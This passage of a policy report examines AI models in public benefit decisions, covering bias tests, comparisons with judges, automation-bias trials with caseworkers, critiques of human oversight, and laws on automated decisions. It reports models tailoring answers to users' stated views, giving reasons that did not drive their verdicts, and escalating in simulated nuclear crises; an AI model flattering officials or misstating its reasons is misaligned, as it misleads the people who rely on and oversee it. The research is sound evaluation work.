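Pokharel and colleagues point out that neither measure detects prejudice, because a biased judge can be perfectly consistent. The usual test for prejudice is to copy each file and change only the person's race, sex or nationality. Suppose an agency changes the claimant's nationality in 1,000 claims, and the outcome changes in 42 of them. In 30, the model refuses only the foreign claimant, and in 12 only the citizen. The refusal rates differ by only 1.8 percentage points, but if nationality made no difference, the 42 cases should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The agency also needs to run identical copies to find out how many outcomes change even when the files are the same.

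Changing only the nationality field won't show every way a person's background affects a model's output, because the model can also infer that background from a name, an address or a way of writing. The agency should vary those too. Small changes to inputs can also indirectly shift outcomes between groups. Pokharel and colleagues cite work on organ transplants in which this happened when language models produced rankings.

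*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* varied such traits in scenarios where a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. A score of 0.1 means that the model spares people with a trait 10 percentage points more often than people without it. For sparing people who obey the law, most GPT-4o models scored 0.8 and humans scored 0.4. For sparing the young, most GPT-4o models scored 0.2 and humans scored 0.5. On sex, most scored about 0.1, close to the human score.

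That match should not reassure an agency, because a benefits office that favoured one sex by 10 points would be discriminating no matter how many people shared the preference. The gap on law-abidingness is also a warning, because it shows that a model's preference can match most people's in direction but be twice as strong. If that tendency carried over to benefits decisions, an old penalty on a claimant's file might count for far more than any legislature intended. It may not carry over, because the test forces a choice between lives, with no option to treat people equally, and GPT-4o is a model from 2024.

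### Models compared with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent but not on whether the defendant was sympathetic. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students had answered much as GPT-4o did.

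The researchers tried to make GPT-4o more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. A summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), concludes that the tendency is "deeply embedded in its architecture", which goes further than the evidence. Failed prompts on one model cannot show that, since further training might well succeed. (Claude wrote the summary, and the researchers lightly edited it.)

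In a later experiment, judges and models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges' answers were inconsistent and contained some errors, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* This is the best evidence that models can be more consistent than officials. Consistency is a real advantage because a judge who is lenient with likeable defendants is comparatively harsh on the rest, who may belong to an unpopular group.

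Posner is less impressed, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. Experienced judges may depart from a rule because they can see that it would produce an injustice. The experiments cannot show whether the judges were doing that or were merely swayed. They also have little bearing on Petra's case, where the law requires the officer to consider her reasons, so even a formalist would have to weigh the hospital stay.

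The consistency may not extend to vaguer legal questions. One federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) studied this use of models to interpret words as ordinary speakers understand them. They found that the models' answers were unstable and poorly matched to people's own.

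### Simulated nuclear crises

Governments also take decisions that no court will review in time. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models in charge of states in seven simulated nuclear crises. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, each with a number: −15 for ceasing military activity and proposing a ceasefire, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The scenarios differed in whether the stakes were equal and whether there was a time limit, which ranged from 12 to 20 turns.

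This design can reveal whether a deadline or higher stakes make a model escalate further. The paper credits the models with sophisticated reasoning, but a player can reason skilfully towards a bad aim. There is also no set of real nuclear crises with known right answers to score the choices against. A model may also be continuing the story that the prompt begins, and stories about nuclear crises tend to escalate. These simulations are therefore useful for finding dangerous tendencies in an adviser, but would be a poor basis for certifying one as safe.

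### Whether stated reasons drive the answer

One of the Reddit posts came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models returned a verdict that nobody was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four verdicts went against him. His conduct was the same in both versions, and the verdicts changed because of his tone. The quoted explanations nevertheless gave his conduct as the reason, describing him as overstepping or judgemental.

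The same method would work on a refusal letter. If a model refuses Petra's claim because she could have phoned from the hospital, the agency can add a note that the ward had no phone and run the claim again. If the model still refuses but now cites something else, the phone was probably not the real reason. If it grants the claim, the phone affected the decision, though other factors may have too. Passing a hundred such checks is some reason to trust the model's stated reasons, but its next decision could still depend on a factor that nobody thought to vary.

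An officer should not take long reasoning with careful second thoughts as a sign that a model's verdict is firm. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 records of models' intermediate reasoning and found signs of checking or reconsidering in 46% of them. Verdicts agreed across the three ways of asking in 38% of the stories where the model checked its answer every time, but in 76% of the stories where it never did. The most likely explanation is that models check more in harder cases.

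### A proposal for testing moral competence

In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed tests that examine more than whether a model's answers sound good. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. A model could perform well by imitating moral reasoning, since its training text includes the classic dilemmas and commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem".

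According to the proposals described in UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, testers should write new cases that a model cannot have seen, including some designed so that it cannot succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. They should repeat each case with different wording and formats, and vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but fine for a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testing irrelevant details alone would be a mistake, because a model that refused every late claim would pass. Petra's agency would need to see the answer change when the hospital stay is reduced from eight weeks to one day, but not when the hospital's name changes.

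Values also differ between cultures, and the researchers suggest a global effort to develop tests for each culture. This is the least developed part of the plan, and perhaps no test can complete it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that moral questions lack the ground truth that other tasks have, since people hold different moral principles. A legislature can at least narrow the disagreement for its own officials. *Position* (2026) distinguishes whether a model shares people's broad values from whether it applies moral norms correctly to a particular case, and finds that researchers have mostly studied broad values. An agency that has a statute and guidance to follow has more need of research on how models apply norms to particular cases.

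Results so far are mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored models on identifying what matters morally, weighing it, giving reasons, reaching a judgement and noticing missing information. Models beat non-experts on stories in which the relevant facts stood out, but several did worse than people when those facts were buried among irrelevant ones, as they are more likely to be in a forty-page benefit file. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that pessimists have overstated their findings, partly because open-ended questions don't draw out everything a model can offer. When frontier models wrote their own marking guides for moral cases, the guides covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in guides written by people. So a current model could help an officer find points they have overlooked, even if its verdicts are unsteady.

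### Moral advice that people prefer

People who argue that models judge well most often cite readers' approval of the models' answers. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. As The Decoder reports, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Appiah sets a high standard, and most officials explain their decisions far less well than he does. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further and claims that a leading model almost always gives a more sensible answer to a moral question than most people would.

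Some of this approval may be due to writing style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier study, in which people compared ChatGPT's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. In *A moral Turing test*, which used models from the GPT-3.5 era, length, typos and the use of "I" affected how far people agreed with a justification. People also agreed less when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had, so approval can be too low as well as too high. Researchers can control for style, as *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* did by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate.

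Even with the style matched, raters see one answer to one letter, so they can't tell whether the model would have advised the opposite if the options had been in reverse order. The result also doesn't affect them. 900 strangers who had never seen page 31 might rate Petra's refusal letter highly.

Consistency doesn't mean that a model's judgement is sound, either. The model that wrongly refused the same spacecraft applications 70 times out of 70 was more consistent than any official. But an agency can find and correct a steady bias more easily than the scattered biases of a few hundred officers.

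### Holding officials to the same tests

Officials would fail many of these tests too. Wasson and colleagues note that people also reverse moral choices when the order or framing changes, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites many experiments in which irrelevant circumstances swayed people's moral judgements. The judges in the war crimes case were influenced by sympathy. Instability alone is therefore not a reason to prefer officials to models, unless officials turn out to be steadier on the same cases.

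An agency could test whether wording and order affect its officers' decisions more than the model's by giving both 300 "good reason" files, each in two versions that differ only in wording or order. Because different officers would read each version, the agency would first have to measure how often two officers disagree about an identical file. If the changes altered 15% of the officers' outcomes and 10% of the model's, the model's greater stability would be a reason to prefer it. The agency should also check the direction of the changes, since a bias in the model would affect every claimant in the same way.

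Such a comparison would not address who is answerable for a decision. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that people should not easily defer to AI systems on moral questions, because the systems cannot bear responsibility. A named official could accept responsibility for a model's judgements, but only if she can find out what they are and change them. In a 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that for close calls he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". On that view, a person should decide Petra's claim even if the model is just as likely to be right, because Petra can then ask that person to defend the decision.

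## Studies of reviewers, officials and citizens

Giving Petra's claim to a named official protects her only if that official notices when the model is wrong. For decades, researchers have studied how people use automated advice, mostly from alarms, autopilots and risk scores. Two trials published in 2026 tested trained caseworkers with output from language models, or with answers written to look like it.

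### Deferring to machines and to people

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she follows the model's recommendation to refuse Petra despite having the discharge letter in front of her, and an error of omission if she never looks for a letter because nothing in the summary prompted her to. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice even when they have good evidence that it is better than their own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews research on both and notes that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it.

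Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in 2023 that tested whether people in the Netherlands defer more to algorithms than to human experts. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 participants had the same result.

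The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

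These results don't show that reviewers catch errors, since people may also defer too much to experts. Selective adherence is a risk that tests of a model alone would miss. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 claimants from the majority and 100 from a minority, and reviewers overturn 30 of the majority refusals and 10 of the minority ones. The review leaves 70 majority claimants and 90 minority claimants wrongly refused, although the model made the same number of errors in each group.

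### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. The caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, help people apply but do not decide claims. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

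*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-3.5. Participants answered questions, discussed them with the model and answered again.

| Test | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP questions, weak chatbots | 49% | 53–73% | 57% |
| SNAP questions, medium chatbots | 49% | 80–93% | 73% |
| SNAP questions, strong chatbots | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |
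| Questions discussed with GPT-3.5 | 56% | 75% | 71% |

People did better with a model than without one in every row, which is a good reason to give caseworkers such tools. But they did not do better than the model by itself, as they would have if they had reliably corrected its errors and kept its correct answers.

The reason is clearest on 35 of the SNAP questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Even on the easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to 30%. Many caseworkers therefore got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own.

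These figures allow a rough estimate of what review adds. If a chatbot answers a share p of such questions correctly, caseworkers using it will answer about 0.73p + 0.185(1 − p) of them correctly. At p = 0.8 that is 62%, better than the 38% they manage alone but worse than the chatbot's 80%. By this estimate, the chatbot alone does better than caseworkers using it whenever it is right more than about 41% of the time.

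The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, so more scepticism would not have solved the problem. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend significantly on the chatbot's quality. The weak correlation is also a reason not to read much into UK caseworkers' confidence in their asylum tools. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar trade-off in information searches. Trust in the chatbot improved people's accuracy when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong. People who considered themselves familiar with the topic were also less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

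The SNAP trial tested something closer to nominal review than to human review. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and they typically took about 37 seconds to answer, with or without a suggestion. Caseworkers would probably have caught more errors if they had been given the policy manual and five minutes. But many officials with a backlog work in conditions closer to the trial's, so the earlier example of reviewers who catch 60% of a model's errors may be optimistic.

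People may also stop using a tool that helped in a trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles raised accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial. (A 40% increase on a score of 49% is about 20 percentage points.) In a 14-week pilot, use tended to decline.

### Unemployment claims in Colorado

A second trial comes much closer to Petra's claim. In Colorado, adjudicators deciding unemployment claims often have to send the claimant or the former employer further questions, such as why the person left. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to suggest topics and draft these questions. Eight adjudicators then worked on 200 past claims, alternating weeks with and without the model. Six reviewers from the state agency compared the resulting questionnaires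 without knowing who or what had written them.

The model saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the assisted versions. All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the model as useful, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey could have bought the tool despite these results.

A comparison with the agency's old files would also have supported buying the model. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote *without* the model during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, since the agency chose them. They were also free of the usual backlog and knew that someone would examine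 their work. The trial can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that an agency might get some of the improvement it hopes for from software by giving its staff more time.

The model may have helped the weaker adjudicators. Two of them reported that it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with its help. The reviewers rated the pair's work well below their colleagues' without the model, but the gap disappeared with it. Two people are too few to establish the effect, but it is plausible because a novice is more likely than an expert to need a reminder to ask where Petra was in April.

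### Forty hours of checking a day

Suppose an agency's model writes 400 summaries a day and a reviewer spends six minutes on each. Reviewing them all takes 40 hours, which is more than five people can cover in a 7.5-hour day, even if they do nothing else. If the agency assigns two people, they can spend an average of 2.25 minutes on each summary.

In six minutes, a reviewer can confirm a date or a sum of money but cannot search the whole file for omissions. Caseworkers in the UK asylum pilot needed roughly 72 minutes for each interview transcript without the tool. At that rate, 400 files would take 480 hours, or one 7.5-hour day for 64 full-time reviewers, and an agency that could afford that many reviewers would not need the summaries.

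Testing the model beforehand would not remove the need for that search. Harvard computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out in ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025) that whether an omission matters depends on what the reader will use the summary for. Meeting minutes that record only the agreed actions are fine for someone who has to carry them out, but not for someone who needs to know who objected.

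### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that if people are poor at catching errors, requiring them to do so could make matters worse by reassuring everyone. The paper examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made *solely* by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who clicks "approve". Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

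Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores supported release, and they treated Black defendants more harshly when they did so. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Green also points out that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

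His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt systems that should not be used. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the accuracy and fairness of a risk score but allowed judges to consult it, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases the court's concerns still apply.

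The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that staff screening reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that these staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike most participants in experiments, they were experienced, had other information about the family and were making real decisions. Design can also help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicting incomes and reoffending relied less on wrong recommendations when software adapted which parts of a language model's analysis they saw.

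Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which nobody can check when they are made. No document shows a judge whether a defendant will reoffend, but an officer can open page 31 and see whether Petra was in hospital. Review should therefore work better for factual claims about a file than for risk scores, provided the officer has time to open it. On this reading, Green's argument is stronger against nominal review and review of predictions than against well-resourced checks of facts.

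Green wants agencies to justify each system in a written report before they use it. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run alone, and he would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the roles of people and software would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved to be.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
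|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | Only people decide |

Under Green's proposal, if the plan includes human oversight, the agency would have to run experiments, first with volunteers and then with practitioners, to show that its staff can provide it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

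Green's proposal would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency. Petra's agency would have to run something like the SNAP trial before claiming that its officers catch the model's errors. But approval could become a formality too, if councillors receive a 200-page technical report a week before the vote. A council could also approve a harsh system because its members want fewer people on benefits, though that decision would at least be public, and voters could punish them for it. The proposal is compatible with a statutory duty to review each decision, but the duty would not be enough without evidence that the review works.

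### Blame without control

Requirements for oversight also affect who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the organisation and the technology. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

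Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. They had investigated badly, but the chief had put the system into use, and by his own account it was wrong 96% of the time.

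An officer who signs eighty refusals a day is in a similar position. If a newspaper finds out that a claimant was in hospital, the agency can point to her signature and the manual that told her to read every file. She did not choose the model, the target or the screen that shows only a summary. It would be fairer to hold her responsible to the extent that she had the four conditions for human review, and to hold whoever withheld them responsible for the rest.

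That standard does not excuse the two DOGE officials who cancelled the humanities grants, because they had control. They set their own pace, wrote the prompt and overruled the acting chairman, so blaming them does not make them a crumple zone for ChatGPT.

### How much officials differ

Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions can be unreliable too. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions by American judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that for about 23% of applicants for US disability insurance, the result could depend on which examiner got the file.

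Magesh and colleagues call the same problem in benefits "benefits roulette". They cite estimates that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, and that 20% to 40% of decisions in the Labor Department's compensation system for injured workers contain errors. If these figures are roughly right, an agency that rejects a model because of its errors may be choosing a process with a higher error rate.

How far this supports automation depends on why officials disagree. If two officers calculate different monthly incomes from the same payslips, at least one has made a mistake, and software that always calculates correctly is an improvement. The same is true if one officer has not heard of last year's change to the rules.

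If judges disagree about whether eight weeks in hospital is a good reason for a late claim, making their answers uniform doesn't make the answers right. A model could replace the two Miami judges and grant 5% of claims, or 88%, with perfect consistency. At 5%, the outcome would no longer depend on which judge heard the claim, but nearly everyone would lose. Someone has to choose the standard first, and the judges' disagreement suggests that nobody with authority has done so clearly. A model could help expose that disagreement, for example by finding similar files with opposite outcomes, so that a tribunal or legislature could settle it.

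Some of the variation may also be desirable. A caseworker who knows a family may reasonably treat it differently from another family with a similar file. Moon and colleagues concluded from their Canadian child welfare study that language models can help trace themes through a long case. They also concluded that the models should not replace the caseworker's decision, because recognising which notes matter takes professional discretion. A stronger model might recognise more of the notes that matter, but it would still lack anything the caseworker knows and has not written down.

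### Chatbots as advisers to ministers

Reviewers check a model's answer to a question someone else has set, but senior officials who use a chatbot to think through a policy choose the question themselves, and often nobody else sees the answer. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, examines this use in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*

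The facts about ministers' use of chatbots are hard to establish. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. He gives one his unsorted ideas, asks it for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, including one asking why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government refused later, broader requests as "vexatious".

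AlgorithmWatch had no real prompts, so it wrote its own. In one test, a policy analyst asked a model to draft replies to two politicians' offices about regulating AI, and to judge which side the evidence supported. The model produced a reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, in which the evidence favoured strong regulation, and one to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, in which it favoured caution. The stated confidence was "medium" both times, although both emails had included a request for an evidence-based answer.

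According to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary*, changing a detail such as the minister's name was enough to reverse the answer in some cases. The published emails do not establish this, because they also expressed opposite opinions. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, and Merz's that it worried about the burden on companies. The reversal could be sycophancy towards those opinions, with the names making no difference. The result is equally bad for a minister, since a politician who states a view and asks for the evidence may get an answer that repeats the view and adds a confidence rating.

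A cleaner test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a university, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model judged it implausible that the foundation would make this argument. That is a reasonable basis for doubting the attribution, but the model lowered its rating of the argument itself. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. AlgorithmWatch stresses that these were small tests and that similar changes often had no such effect, so the results show that a source can affect a rating but not how often it does.

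The influence could grow when many officials use the same chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots und demokratische Entscheidungstragerinnen* (2026), its guidance for officials, warns that apparent consensus may only reflect similar answers to similar prompts. For example, if five advisers recommend the same three options for pension reform after asking the same model, the minister could mistake the model's answer for five independent opinions.

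AlgorithmWatch also criticises official guidance for demanding human oversight without describing it. An official who skims an answer and approves it is technically "in the loop". AlgorithmWatch's own guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, apply when the chatbot's selection, framing or emphasis might influence a decision, and don't require a full check of every prompt. This threshold is sensible, but a minister who uses a chatbot to structure his thoughts would meet it almost every day.

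### When citizens accept automated decisions

People who claim benefits have reasons to want both more automation and less. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), SNAP applicants complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently and that applicants could not check how the agency had calculated their benefits. Some hoped that language models would explain decisions and make caseworkers more consistent. One wanted the rules standardised "so everybody's on the same page". These accounts are detailed and first-hand, but they do not show how common such views are.

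Surveys reach more people but often cover situations that few have thought through. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States were against. The question did not specify who would build or control the algorithm, so some of the support may reflect dislike of politicians more than confidence in software.

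People are more cautious about AI in experiments that compare specific arrangements. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) showed each of 572 people in Germany one of three ways of making European Union policy: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants rated politicians alone as the most open to citizens' participation. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

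Choice experiments vary several features at once to find out which ones matter. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) asked more than 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. The systems differed in accuracy, cost, data sharing and human involvement. More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable, but it had less effect on whether people thought the system was fair.

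So a government that wants public acceptance has an incentive to advertise a human in the loop, an assurance Green considers hollow. Participants in these experiments had no reason to assume that the reviewer would have only six minutes or see only a summary. Researchers could test how much such details matter by giving half the participants a realistic account of the review, including the share of errors that reviewers miss. If acceptance fell sharply, the original answers would have measured support for a safeguard the agency does not provide.

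Even well-informed acceptance would show only that people *believe* a decision is legitimate. If a survey had shown people only the letters cancelling the humanities grants, it might well have found that most thought the cancellations were properly authorised, although the court found that they were not.

Public attitudes still matter for other reasons. People may not apply for money they are entitled to if they distrust a system, or appeal its decisions if they trust it too much. A legislature deciding whether to authorise automated refusals should also know what voters think. But even if 80% of the public approved of automated benefit decisions in general, Petra would still be entitled to ask which law allowed this one and whether anyone had read page 31.

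## Legal rules on automated public decisions

Claimants in real countries can ask the same two questions as Petra, and the answers vary widely. The EU restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Germany adds a limit based on the type of decision, Canada and the United States attach duties to the riskiest uses, and France relies heavily on telling people that an algorithm was involved.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
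|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No significant decision by machine alone, unless a law, a contract or the person's consent allows it | Applies since 2018, with changes under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Machine-only decisions allowed with notice and human intervention on request | Relevant part applies since February 2026 |
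| German administrative procedure law | No fully automated decision where the agency has discretion | Applies since 2017 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Duties that grow with a system's impact | Applies since 2019, revised in 2025 |
| High-risk rules of the EU AI Act | Overseers with the competence and authority to override the system | Most duties start on 2 December 2027 |
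| US memorandum M-25-21 | Impact assessment, training and appeals for high-impact uses | Applies since April 2025 |
| France's Digital Republic Act | Notice that an algorithm was used, and an explanation on request | Applies since 2017 |

### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusing a benefit clearly has legal effects, so a dispute with an agency would mostly be about whether the decision was solely automated. A national law can still authorise full automation if it includes suitable safeguards. Health data have extra protection, so Petra's discharge letter would make full automation harder to justify.

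The EU's highest court, the CJEU, partly closed an obvious loophole in Article 22, which is to let software produce a score and have a person announce the decision. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit-scoring company involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA maintained that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as a preparatory act. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

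A model that recommends refusals is in much the same position as SCHUFA if clerks nearly always follow it. The parallel isn't perfect, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and the court worried about a gap in protection between them, which doesn't arise when an agency runs its own model. The court also did not settle how much a clerk must read for an approval to be the clerk's own decision. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities is more specific. Under it, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements are close to the four conditions for human review, although guidance does not bind a court.

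In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in some areas and human intervention a formality. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

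The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. An agency there may now take most significant decisions by machine alone if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. Under the new act, a decision counts as machine-only if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which is clearer than Article 22's "solely" because a token signature is not enough. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful, and a government with a large backlog might be tempted to set a low standard.

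### Decisions that involve discretion

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the final say on how a vague term applies, which German courts grant to officials in a few areas, such as marking exams. If the income limit is 900, software could refuse an applicant who earns 1,400, provided a statute allowed it. Software could not decide alone whether to accept a late claim if the law says an officer *may* accept it, because that wording gives the officer discretion.

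This fits the evidence fairly well, since models are more reliable at applying a clear limit than at weighing reasons. But someone has to notice that a case involves discretion. A model that overlooks the discharge letter would treat Petra's claim as simply late and send it for an automated decision.

Under a separate, looser rule for social benefits, an agency may automate a decision unless the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would otherwise miss. An agency using a system that never processes the claimant's comments would probably break this rule, even if all the calculations were correct.

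### Duties that depend on risk

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a system. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that determines which of four impact levels applies. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and anyone refused a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation.

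The score depends on safeguards as well as impact. A system with 55% of the maximum impact score is at level III, but strong enough safeguards reduce its score by 15%. This moves it to level II, which doesn't require a person to make the decision. The reduction rewards careful departments, but it also gives them a reason to overrate their safeguards, which they grade themselves.

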